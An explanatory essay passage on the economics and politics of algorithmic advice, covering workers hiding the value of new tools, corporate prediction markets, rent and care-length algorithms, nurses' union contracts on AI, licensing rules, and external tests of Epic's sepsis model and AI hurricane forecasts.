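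At one factory, the owner told the researchers that the die gave only two to four extra pentagons per sheet. His cutter privately told them it gave ten to twelve, but repeated the lower figure when the owner walked in. The owner then asked him to cut a sheet, was satisfied with the result, and later adopted the die. At another factory, the cutter turned down the money because he didn't expect the owner to pay him for the extra pentagons.

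The groups were small, but chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. It is less clear which part of the offer worked, because the researchers not only paid the workers but also warned owners about the conflict and had cutters demonstrate the die in front of them, so that owners didn't have to rely on the cutter's word. Atkin and colleagues argue that the payment didn't work simply by making the die cheaper to adopt, because the whole subsidy, $320, was less than the median factory would save in a month.

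### Why the owners listened

The owners believed their cutters despite knowing that the cutters were paid by the piece. Atkin and colleagues explain this with a version of Crawford and Sobel's model, in which an adviser with a stake in the decision can still be worth listening to. In their version, a new die could be one of three kinds.

| New die | Good for the owner? | Good for the cutter? | What the cutter says |
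| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Slower, saves nothing** | No | No | It's bad |
| **Slower, saves material** | Yes | No | It's bad |
| **Faster, saves nothing** | Yes | Yes | It's good |

The cutter's advice is right about two of the three. An owner who thinks that few new dies save material does well to follow it, though he will miss the ones that do. He could pay cutters more for using a material-saving die, but he may not think of it, or may expect such dies too rarely to justify a new pay scheme. The reason owners gave most often for not changing the pay scheme was that workers would then expect extra pay for other things.

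The factories' history supports this account, since cutters in Sialkot evidently had no general objection to new tools. In 1994, some factories began using a die that cut two pentagons at once, which was faster but saved no material. All 14 owners who could remember how quickly they adopted it said it took them less than six months, and 23 of 24 said their cutters had not resisted.

The same thing can happen with an algorithm whenever the employer gains from it, the employee loses, and the employer depends on the employee to find out whether it works. Suppose an algorithm plans delivery routes that save fuel but allow fewer stops an hour, and the company pays its drivers by the stop. The drivers earn less on the new routes, so if the manager asks about them, the drivers will complain a lot about blocked roads. Some of the roads may really be blocked, which makes the other complaints more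 believable.

False reports about an algorithm may go undetected for longer than those in Sialkot did. A factory owner can count the pentagons from one sheet in a few minutes, but the delivery manager would need weeks of records to compare the old routes with the new ones. Amit Khandelwal, one of the researchers, says in Columbia Business School's account of the study that employers may have to share the benefits of a new technology with their workers to get honest reports about it. But a driver who earns a bonus for using the algorithm has a reason to praise it even if its routes are poor.

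### Forecasts from a company's own staff

A company can also get forecasts without going through the managers responsible for a project. In a *prediction market*, employees trade a security that pays 1 if an event happens, such as a product launching on time, and 0 if it doesn't. A price of 0.2 can be read as a 20 percent chance that the launch will be on time. This forecast comes without an explanation, because the price draws on what many employees know but doesn't show what that is.

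Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a producer of basic materials. The Ford market's forecasts of weekly car sales had an average squared error 25 percent lower than those of the company's expert, so the typical error was about 13 percent smaller. With only six car models and 13 weeks of data, a difference this large could be due to chance (*p* = 0.104).

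The markets at Google and Koch also did better than experts, but this was an easier test for them. The experts there had only chosen the possible ranges for outcomes such as the number of Gmail users at the end of a quarter, and may not have tried as hard as Ford's forecaster.

Not every market did well. Ford also asked employees to predict which new features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would appeal to focus groups. Features that divided employees almost never won over the focus groups, but their prices were far too high. At Google, prices overstated the chances of success, mainly the chances that projects would finish on time. People working on a project and their friends were more likely to bet on its success, while other well-informed employees tended to bet against them. The bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied.

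*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015), the published version of the study, again concludes that the markets improved on expert forecasts at all three companies. The economist Alex Tabarrok wrote about it in a Marginal Revolution post, *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Robin Hanson commented that whether the markets worked depends on what "worked" means, because the companies had discontinued them.

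Hanson blames managers, and has long argued that they use forecasts for purposes other than accuracy. A manager may announce an ambitious deadline to motivate her team or win a bigger budget, and if she misses it, she can say that nobody saw the problem coming. That excuse is harder to make if, months earlier, a prediction market gave her project a 20 percent chance of finishing on time. Her boss can also learn about the project from the market without her help, so she loses some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

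Hanson has a stake in this argument, since he devised the pricing rule that Ford's and Koch's markets used, and if companies drop prediction markets because managers feel threatened, his design isn't at fault. A senior Google executive responded quite differently from those managers. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire someone to lead an important new project, and employees had bet heavily that it would keep failing. He joked at a company meeting about their lack of "brown-nosing" and said management had looked into the problem and changed its plans. Google met the hiring goal that quarter.

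There are less political explanations for why companies gave up the markets.

- **Few traders.** A company has to keep some projects secret from most of its staff, and with few traders a handful of biased people can move the price. Ford and Koch used an automatic market maker so that people could always trade, but it couldn't supply information that the traders lacked.
- **Weak rewards.** Google's prizes came to between $25 and $100 a quarter per active trader. Ford gave out a few $100 gift certificates and Koch paid nothing, though 57 of the 58 people it invited took part.
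- **Low value.** A better forecast is worth paying for only if it changes a decision. If Ford's expert typically missed weekly sales of a model by 100 cars and the market missed by 87, the difference might not change how many cars Ford built.

Koch's markets are a partial test of Hanson's account. They covered outside events such as commodity prices and elections, so they didn't embarrass anyone running a project. They lasted for years, as Hanson's account would predict. But his comment implies that Koch eventually gave them up too, which is hard to blame on threatened project managers. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes a mixed record for such markets at Google and many other companies, so one explanation may not fit them all.

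### Quiet resistance

Managers can close a prediction market, but employees further down usually have to resist in other ways. In *Algorithms in Practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin describes how legal professionals in American criminal courts responded to risk scores. Court administrators were often enthusiastic about the scores, while judges and prosecutors often ignored them. Some people criticised the scores openly. Others put off using them, or adjusted the information they entered until the score matched their own opinion of the defendant.

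Sarah Brayne and Christin found similar tactics among police officers and court staff in *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021). Some ignored the software, while others obstructed data collection. Both groups worried that the software would make their skills less valuable and help their superiors monitor them. Police officers had particular reason to worry about monitoring, because data that help predict crime can also show where each officer has been. Brayne and Christin conclude that the technology moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it.

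Override figures understate disagreement when staff change a score's inputs instead of overriding it openly. Suppose a probation officer disagrees with a risk score in 20 cases out of 100. She openly overrides it in 5 and changes an answer on the form in the other 15 to get the score she wants. The court's records will show that she followed the algorithm in 95 percent of cases. They will also attribute 15 of her own judgements to the algorithm, making both her track record and the algorithm's inaccurate.

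Paul Meehl's 1954 book compared clinicians with formulas. Three decades later, in *Causes and Effects of My Disturbing Little Book* (1986), he listed the reasons he thought his colleagues still resisted the formulas. Some reasons were self-interested, such as the fear of losing one's job to a formula. Psychologists also wanted to protect their professional self-image and were attached to theories that a simple formula didn't use. Meehl thought others didn't know the evidence, disliked computers, found it dehumanising to treat a patient as a number, or had mistaken ideas about ethics.

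Meehl's list describes people who disagreed with him in this dispute. It also mixes their interests with objections that deserve an answer. Someone who thinks a formula treats patients as numbers may be making a moral claim that evidence of the formula's accuracy cannot refute.

### Rent recommendations

Owners in Sialkot wanted the savings but didn't know how to get them, whereas an organisation that knows what it gains from an algorithm can insist that staff follow it, even when neither the staff nor the people affected can see the reasons. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends a rent for each apartment. In ProPublica's 2022 investigation *Rent Going Up? One Company's Algorithm Could Be Why*, Heather Vogell and colleagues reported that landlords adopted as many as 90 percent of its recommendations. One of the software's developers told them that leasing agents had "too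 much empathy" compared with a computer.

In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that RealPage used private data from competing landlords to help them all charge more, and that it made recommendations easy to accept and hard to reject. Landlords could have the software accept recommendations automatically within limits. Staff who wanted to depart from a recommendation had to give a reason, even though nobody had to explain the recommendation itself. RealPage denied breaking the law and said that landlords were free to set their own rents.

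A leasing agent who thinks a recommended rent is too high may be right if only her building charges it. For example, a hypothetical landlord who rents out 100 apartments at $1,500 a month collects $150,000. If he alone raises the rent to $1,600 and 10 tenants leave, his income falls to $144,000. If nearby landlords raise their rents too and only 3 tenants leave, it rises to $155,200. The recommendation is therefore good advice only if the other landlords also follow it. If most of them did, it would build up an excellent track record, but the extra income would come from tenants paying higher rents.

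In November 2025, the department and RealPage proposed a settlement. The software would no longer use competitors' private data to set current rents, and could train on such data only if it was at least a year old. RealPage would also remove or redesign features that discouraged price cuts. It admitted no wrongdoing. In a separate case brought by renters, a group of landlords agreed in 2025 to pay more than $140 million. These settlements don't establish that the allegations were true.

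### Predicted nursing-home stays

The dispute over nH Predict concerns patients in the United States who need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The program predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing them with earlier patients. UnitedHealth, which bought the company behind the program in 2020, also insures many of these patients through Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public health scheme for older people, so it saves money when their stays are short.

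Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth Pushed Employees to Follow an Algorithm to Cut Off Medicare Patients' Rehab Care* (2023) that managers told staff to keep rehab stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm predicted. If that is accurate, staff had almost no room to use what they knew about a patient. UnitedHealth says the program helps plan care and doesn't determine coverage.

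Patients' families sued in November 2023, alleging that the program had a 90 percent error rate, because about nine in ten appealed refusals were reversed. They also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. On those figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800. We can't infer from the reversals how often the program was wrong overall, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The small number of appeals doesn't show that the program was usually right either, because a sick 85-year-old may give up or pay for the care herself.

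Even an accurate prediction about a group of patients could be a bad rule for deciding when to stop paying for each patient's care. If the program correctly predicts that half of the group will need more than 17 days, an insurer that stops paying on day 17 will stop too early for half of them.

In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the families proceed with their claims that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients. He did not decide whether the allegations about the program were true. Federal rules in force since 2024 require Medicare Advantage insurers to base coverage decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, so they can't rely on an algorithm's prediction alone.

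If staff follow a program in 99 cases out of 100, we can infer that someone with power over them wants this and probably gains from it. The staff might comply just as closely if the program's predictions were poor. Low compliance isn't evidence of bad advice either, since the cutters in Sialkot rejected a die that worked. To find out whether nH Predict's advice was correct, someone would have to follow the patients after payment stopped and count how many had gone home well and how many were back in hospital.

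## How professions, unions and industries oppose or promote algorithmic advice

The cutters in Sialkot could keep a better tool out of one factory at a time. People with similar interests can keep algorithmic advice out of a whole industry by acting together, through a strike, a licensing rule or a public vote. Companies that sell the advice also organise to promote it.

### Why small groups often win

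The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose can defeat a much larger group that would gain more in total. Suppose an algorithm that processes insurance claims would save a million patients $3 a year each and cost 1,000 claims reviewers $2,000 a year each. The patients would gain $3 million a year in total and the reviewers would lose $2 million, but many reviewers would write to a legislator about losing $2,000, and hardly any patients would write about saving $3.

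Even the reviewers are each tempted to leave the campaigning to others, because a law that saves their jobs also saves the jobs of colleagues who contributed nothing. Olson thought that large groups overcome this problem only if they can compel people to join or can offer members something that outsiders don't get, such as cheap insurance. Unions and professional associations solved it long before AI arrived, but patients mostly haven't. A vendor that expects to earn $50 million a year from the algorithm doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't need others to join its campaign.

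*Vested Interests in a Positive Theory of Stagnation and Growth* (Krusell and Ríos-Rull, 1996) explains why skilled people can lose from new technology. In its model, people become skilled by working with one technology, and that skill is useless with the next. For example, a reviewer might earn $30,000 a year more than a beginner because she knows the present system. If a new system would make everyone $5,000 a year better off but wipe out her advantage, she would lose $25,000 a year until she retires. A 22-year-old who hasn't learned the present system would gain $5,000 a year. If skilled reviewers can outvote beginners, they will ban the new system. If the beginners win, they will learn the new system and in time have their own reason to oppose its successor.

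The reviewers might do better to accept the algorithm and demand a share of the gains. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, argue that a powerful group will usually prefer this, unless the new technology also threatens its power. Suppose a group earns 10 now and is promised 15 if it accepts the technology. If the technology then removes its power, the others can stop paying and the group can't make them resume. So it blocks a change that could have made everyone richer. Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind governments such as those of nineteenth-century Russia and Austria-Hungary, which obstructed railways and factories. In a later paper, they add that rulers who feel secure rarely block technology, because they expect to stay in power anyway.

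A union's power rests on its threat to stop work. An algorithm that can do the work weakens that threat, so the union becomes less able to enforce whatever the employer promised in return for accepting the algorithm. If Acemoglu and Robinson's argument about governments also applies to workplaces, a union could reasonably refuse an offer that looks generous for this reason.

### A vote that the winners lose

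People may also vote against a change that would benefit most of them, as Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). In a simple example, 51 of 100 voters would gain 5 each from a reform and the other 49 would lose 1 each, for a total gain of 255 and a total loss of 49. If everyone knew which group they were in, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49.

Now suppose that only 49 of the winners know who they are. The other 51 voters know that 2 of them will win and 49 will lose, but not which. Each of them expects

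(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 ≈ −0.76,

so all 51 vote no and the reform fails. None of them is biased or afraid of risk. If a government imposed the reform anyway, the two hidden winners would discover their luck, and a vote to repeal it would fail by 51 to 49. A bad reform that gets through can be repealed once people see the results, but nobody sees the results of a good one that never gets through.

The outcome depends on how many of the winners know they will win.

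| Winners who know | What each other voter expects | Votes in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +2.06 | 100 |
| 41 | +0.02 | 100 |
| 42 | −0.07 | 42 |
| 49 | −0.76 | 49 |
| 51 | −1.00 | 51 |

Fernandez and Rodrik wrote about trade reform, so the claim that unexplained advice makes winners harder to identify is an inference, though a plausible one in some cases. If a court releases defendants according to a published list of points, a person can add up her own points and see whether the list would help her, but she can't do that with a score from an opaque model. Hiding the reasons from two of the winners would be enough to defeat the reform in the example.

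But the reform could still pass if even fewer people knew whether they would gain or lose. When nobody knows who will win, every voter expects to gain about 2 and the reform passes unanimously. Opacity can therefore raise or lower support. Whether people know how they would fare also depends on what else is disclosed, since a vendor could publish its results for patients of different ages and illnesses without explaining any recommendation.

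People who would lose income because of algorithmic advice can often tell without an explanation of how it works. A claims reviewer, for example, can see that the software is meant to do her job, so she has a reason to campaign against it, while the patients it would help may not know that they have a reason to support it.

### The bail-bond industry and California's vote

In August 2018, California passed a law to abolish cash bail and have courts use risk assessments to help decide whom to release before trial. Under cash bail, a defendant who can't afford the full amount typically pays a bail agent a nonrefundable tenth of it, and the agent guarantees the rest. The law would have ended that business in the state. The bail industry gathered enough signatures to suspend the law and put it to a public vote as Proposition 25, and in November 2020 voters rejected it by about 56 to 44 percent.

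Unlike the bail agents, some of the law's opponents had no vested interest. Human Rights Watch wanted to end cash bail but opposed the law because it thought the tools would carry over racial bias from arrest records and judges would get too much power to detain people. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted risk assessment for years, withdrew its support for the tools in February 2020.

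That makes the objection more credible but not decisive. Judges have biases too, and cash bail keeps people in jail because they can't pay. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, about 90 percent of bail judges did worse than a simple points system. A fair test would compare the tool's errors and racial gaps with those of judges using cash bail.

The vote is also poor evidence of what Californians thought of algorithms, because one ballot question covered both ending cash bail and replacing it with risk scores. Supporters of cash bail voted no, and so did people who opposed it but didn't want risk scores in its place.

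### Strikes and contracts over AI in hospitals

National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, has campaigned against hospital algorithms for longer than most unions. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) traces the union's suspicion to the electronic records that Kaiser Permanente's California hospitals introduced in 2004. Systems like these began to influence decisions staff used to make, such as how many nurses a ward needs. The union says it doesn't reject AI altogether but argues that current tools raise false alarms, miss things a nurse would notice and serve disadvantaged patients worse. It also wants hospitals to hire more nurses. The union has got some hospitals to negotiate over the systems but hasn't stopped hospitals from using them, according to *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu).

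About 15,000 nurses in its New York affiliate went on strike on 12 January 2026 at the private hospital systems Montefiore, Mount Sinai and NewYork-Presbyterian. Marcelo and Peltz (2026), in *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards*, report that about 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai ratified three-year contracts on 11 February, while those at NewYork-Presbyterian rejected a similar proposal and stayed on strike. They accepted a revised deal on 21 February with 93 percent in favour, according to HealthDay's *Final Group of Striking Nurses Returns to Work in New York* (2026). The union said all the contracts included raises of more than 12 percent over three years, more staff and protections against AI. Nurses voted on the whole package, so nobody can tell how much pay they would have given up for the AI terms alone.

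The AI terms soon led to a new dispute. When 12 nurses in Montefiore's utilization review department returned from the strike, they had to use software from Datavant, according to Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them*. Their job was to use patients' charts to show insurers that care was medically necessary. They assumed the software was meant to clear the backlog from the strike, but they had to keep using it afterwards. On 28 May, the hospital notified all 12 in writing that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days, according to Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*.

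NYSNA's *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), a statement from the New York union, says the layoffs violate the contract. Montefiore says the union's account is inaccurate and that the software is a nonclinical program that helps with paperwork. Who is right depends on the wording of the clause and what the software does. If the union is right, the hospital broke a promise less than four months after making it. Acemoglu and Robinson's groups refuse deals because of this kind of risk.

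The Los Angeles Times' *Kaiser workers launch war against AI* reports that in February 2026 therapists and other mental health staff at Kaiser in Northern California wanted a pledge that AI would only assist workers and never replace them. Kaiser instead offered to bargain if new AI changed their working conditions, which would let it introduce a better tool after talking to the union. The pledge would rule out replacement however good the tool was, so it primarily protects jobs, and it protects patients only if the therapists do better than the tool.

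Two later agreements each covered a single hospital. Nurses at Munson in Traverse City, Michigan, reached a tentative deal in June 2026 that their union said had guardrails around AI. Interlochen Public Radio's *As nurses reach agreement with Munson Hospital* (2026) notes that the hospital hadn't yet bought any AI tools for taking nurses' notes or making diagnoses, so the nurses were bargaining over tools they expected. At Allegheny General in Pittsburgh, about 1,500 nurses voted by 99 percent to authorise a strike on 15 October 2026 and ratified a contract on 26 October that runs to 13 October 2029. *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that the contract raises pay by nearly 16 percent on average and contains the hospital's first agreement on AI, which is meant to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement.

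Staffing ratios keep a minimum number of nurses on the ward whatever the software recommends, while a right to use clinical judgement lets a nurse override the software. The evidence on judges and hiring managers suggests that this right allows many bad overrides along with the good ones.

Unions don't always get even advance notice of AI. In August 2026, an arbitration board ruled on a contract between Ontario's hospitals and OPSEU, a public-sector union, covering 14,000 hospital employees. The union wanted the hospitals to tell it about any AI they expected to use. The board refused, Global News reports, saying that existing contract language on technological change was enough and that giving notice would be too onerous. It said AI is everywhere in high-tech equipment and suppliers often guard it as intellectual property.

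The first reason has some force, because a hospital may not know which of its scanners contain AI. The second is weaker, because a hospital can tell staff that it plans to buy a program even if the supplier's secrets prevent it from explaining how the program works. In its *Kaleida Health Master Negotiations 2025 Proposal* (2025), the union 1199SEIU asked Kaleida, a hospital group in western New York, more narrowly for notice only of major new technology that affects employees, and for access to managers who understand it. By contrast, Harvard University's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rejects a union's proposed clause and leaves decisions about AI to the university's sole discretion, though the union may raise concerns in a committee.

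Workers' interests also differ between unions. Hsu reports that the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has asked its 900,000 members to urge officials to oppose any moratorium on data centres, which provide its members with years of work.

### Who may give advice at all

Unlike a union, which bargains with an employer, a profession can ask the state to make its rivals illegal. Licensing laws determine who may diagnose, prescribe, treat or represent a client. They protect the public from unqualified practitioners, and they also protect the incomes of licence holders. A rule that only a licensed human may give certain advice applies even when an algorithm would give better advice.

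In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy or make treatment decisions. Licensed therapists may still use it for administrative and some other support work. A California bill backed by the state's psychological association would forbid companies to offer therapy without a licensed professional. The association argues that chatbots miss nuances, with possibly catastrophic results, according to the Los Angeles Times. Several families have sued AI companies after their children died by suicide.

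Those cases mostly involve chatbots that nobody designed as therapists, so they are better evidence against unsupervised general chatbots than against every therapy program. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) found that people who used a purpose-built program improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial did not compare the program with a human therapist, and researchers monitored the conversations. But many people who need a therapist are on a waiting list, and a ban on such programs would keep them from using one while they wait.

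Doctors have won a similar rule about insurance. Since January 2025, a California law sponsored by the state's medical association has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers can use AI to assist, but it can't refuse care on its own. Doctors have a stake in this rule too, because they benefit when insurers pay for the treatments they order. They also have a good argument for it, because the insurer's program may lack information that the treating doctor has about the patient.

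Whether the rule helps depends on how carefully the doctor reviews each case. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, but if it is accurate, requiring a doctor's signature adds cost and very little checking.

The newest dispute is over prescribing. Utah has allowed a pilot project in which a chatbot renews prescriptions. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that supporters expect the chatbot to save clinicians time, while physician associations oppose removing human oversight. Doctronic, which runs the pilot, charges patients for renewals, and doctors earn money from some of the visits the chatbot would replace, so both have a financial stake.

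The pilot starts by having doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Even if they find no serious errors, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 80, at 95 percent confidence. That rate would be alarming for a blood thinner but perhaps acceptable for a skin cream. The doctors' objection would be stronger if they could show how often a busy practice makes serious mistakes when renewing the same drugs.

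Lawyers opposed DoNotPay, a company that advertised a "robot lawyer". In January 2023, its founder dropped a plan to have an AI tell a driver what to say in traffic court through an earpiece. He said state bar officials had threatened him with prosecution. Their profession stood to lose business, but the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency without that stake, later supported their concern. In 2024, the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay settled for $193,000.

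### Vendors, hospitals and insurers

The organisations that promote AI have at least as clear a stake as those that resist it. Mills Rodrigo reports that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, launched a virtual-nurse project with Hippocratic AI at a cost of $9 an hour per agent. A registered nurse in the United States earns about $40 an hour. The US health secretary has said that AI nurses can make diagnoses as well as any doctor. The lower price gives hospitals a strong reason to hope that the advice is correct, but neither the price nor the health secretary's endorsement shows that it is.

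A customer can also own part of the seller. Kaiser's clinicians use a note-taking program called Abridge, and Kaiser's venture capital arm has invested in the company that makes it. Kaiser told the Los Angeles Times that it keeps investment decisions separate from its other decisions.

In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot in six states in which technology companies use AI to review requests for certain treatments. Their pay includes a share of what Medicare saves by not funding care they judge unnecessary. This gives them a reason to judge more care unnecessary, much as the consultant in Crawford and Sobel's model had a reason to recommend more spending. A clinician has to approve each refusal.

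Vendors also lobby over which products regulators examine. Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that doesn't explain its advice is therefore more likely to be reviewed. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that interpreted the exemption narrowly, and an industry coalition petitioned the agency to withdraw it. The AI Now Institute, an advocacy group critical of the industry, says that some AI firms try to rewrite such rules while others exploit gaps in them.

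Sellers' claims about AI in hospitals can be as biased as workers' complaints about it. Many hospitals bought programs that write doctors' notes from recordings of visits. Studies have found that these programs save anywhere from almost no time to 22 minutes a day. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that people had expected the programs to save hours, but "those savings did not materialize." At Mount Sinai in New York, the director of a unit that uses an AI agent to phone patients before heart procedures said it had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse there testified that nurses still have to check the agent's work. If the 200 hours don't account for that checking, the true saving is smaller.

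### The sepsis model and its external test

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic records to US hospitals, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, but kept the formula secret. Hundreds of hospitals used the model. Epic reported that it scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

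*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports that Epic's sepsis model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven in eight alerts were false. Staff had already recognised most of the cases it caught. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or one for every 38 alerts, so its advice added little to what doctors and nurses already knew.

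Epic disputed the study, saying the researchers had not adjusted the model to their hospital, which they would have done before using it. Casey Ross reported in STAT in 2021 that Epic had given some hospitals financial rewards worth up to $1 million for using its products, including its algorithms. In 2022, Epic revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' records before using it.

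Kamran and colleagues (2024) found another weakness in the original model in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. According to the University of Michigan, the model was right 87 percent of the time with data from a patient's whole stay, but only 53 percent with data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order that test when they already suspect an infection, so much of the model's apparent foresight seems to have come from the doctors' own suspicions.

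Other evidence favours Epic. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomly assigned about 600 emergency patients to have the model's alerts shown to staff or hidden. Patients whose alerts were shown got antibiotics roughly 40 minutes sooner. A model that ranks patients poorly can still help if it makes someone look at a patient earlier, and an emergency department differs from a ward where doctors already know the patients. So although the Michigan results show that Epic's figures were too high for that hospital, sepsis alerts may still be useful elsewhere.

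Nurses complained about such alerts from experience, but they couldn't have measured the error rate from the bedside. A nurse sees the false alarms but rarely learns how many cases the model missed on other wards. Researchers with access to thousands of records could measure the error rate by comparing each score with what happened to the patient, so they didn't need the formula.

### Telling a protective motive from a sound objection

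Knowing that an objector has a stake does little to help a hospital judge whether the objection is right. Suppose 40 percent of new tools do more harm than good, and a union objects to 90 percent of the harmful ones and 60 percent of the useful ones. Its objection raises the chance that a tool is harmful from 40 to 50 percent. If the union doesn't object, the chance falls to about 14 percent. A vendor has the opposite bias, so its praise for its own product is almost no evidence that the product is good, while a warning from it would be strong evidence of a problem. It matters more whether the objector offers evidence that someone else can check.

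AI error rates also need to be compared with human ones. Maxim Topaz, a nurse and professor at Columbia University, told Interlochen Public Radio about a Stanford study in which the best AI models made 12 to 15 errors per 100 cases and the worst made 40. The figures support his argument that hospitals should test tools before using them, but they don't show that a hospital should do without the best models. That depends on how many errors its staff make in the same cases.

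Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser hospital, estimates that about half the alerts he has to check are false. That rate could still be excellent if a check takes five minutes and a missed case is often fatal. His stronger point is that each check takes nurses away from patients they already know are in danger. A hospital could test this by recording how long the checks take and what happens to the other patients meanwhile.

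Marilyn Shuler, one of the nurses Montefiore laid off, asked the hospital to stop the layoffs, keep a licensed nurse on the final review, use AI to support nurses and talk to the people who do the work. A final review by a nurse addresses the danger that software will mishandle complicated cases. Stopping the layoffs would save jobs even if the software handled those cases well. People can sincerely want both, but stopping the layoffs needs a different justification, such as fairness to someone who has worked at the hospital for 39 years. Whether employers should compensate such workers doesn't depend on whether the software's advice is correct.

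Shuler argues in the Bronx Times piece *Montefiore just replaced nurses with AI, that’s not good for patients* that no independent published evidence shows that this kind of software matches an experienced nurse. This lack of evidence is a reason to test the software, but it doesn't prove that the software is worse. Montefiore could compare how many refusals insurers reversed on similar cases before and after the change, as long as it also counted refusals that nobody challenged. The hospital has some incentive to get this right, since it loses income when an insurer refuses to pay. But a patient with a rare illness may lose far more than the hospital if the software drops her case.

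Sometimes a group with a stake in the outcome has the best evidence because its members have information the software lacks. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, issued with the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, says that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs. That is probably true of workload, but workers are only sometimes best placed to judge whether the AI is right about a patient.

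Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada, says he refused to give a patient intravenous fluids that the charge nurse had ordered because of a sepsis alert. The patient had low blood pressure, but Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone and knew that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid. A doctor who overheard the argument chose a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. On this account, Hart's private information was especially useful because it pointed to a specific danger and another professional could check it by looking at the patient. Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy researcher at Berkeley, told Scientific American that the models will never have everything a clinician sees, such as how a patient walks or answers questions.

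A general feeling that something is wrong is harder to assess than a specific objection, and professionals who trust such feelings often do worse than a formula. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, says she often has them, but her objection to the BioButton was more specific. The hospital had introduced this chest sensor, which raised alerts about changes in vital signs, and managers had said it could help detect bleeding strokes early. Beebe pointed out that the early signs are drowsiness, slurred speech and loss of balance, and that the sensor measured only heart rate, temperature and breathing.

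Beebe's union contract gave her the right to a formal discussion, and the hospital piloted the device alongside its existing monitors for about a year. It then decided not to adopt the device because the alerts offered no clear advantage. Beebe says nurses were catching the sickest patients much faster than the sensor did.

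## Ways to get correct advice used without an explanation

One substitute for an explanation is to compare results. UC Davis Health could reject the BioButton without knowing how the sensor produced its alerts, because a pilot showed whether the alerts helped. Other substitutes rely on a proof, an auditor or a rival adviser. Sometimes people already believe the advice, and the obstacle is that following it will leave someone worse off.

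### Scored forecasts of hurricanes

In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, to help forecast tropical storms. Conventional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while DeepMind's learns patterns from past weather, so forecasters can't see why it predicts one path over another. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that this makes him and his colleagues a little uncomfortable, because "we like to know why you're getting the right answer".

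They use the model anyway, because the Center keeps score. It issues a forecast for each storm every six hours, looking up to five days ahead, and after the season it compares them all with what the storms did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define the skill of a forecast as

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error,

where the baseline for a storm's path is a simple formula that knows how the storm is moving and how past storms behaved, but nothing about the current atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the Center's official forecasts for two days ahead missed by 53 nautical miles on average. Their skill was 72 percent, which means that the baseline missed by about 190.

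The table compares DeepMind's model with the official forecasts for 2025.

| | Atlantic | Eastern Pacific |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Path** | Slightly better up to 3 days ahead | Better from 2 to 5 days ahead |
| **Strength** | About equal at most ranges, worse at 12 hours and 4 days | Best single model up to 2 days ahead, but behind regional hurricane models after that |

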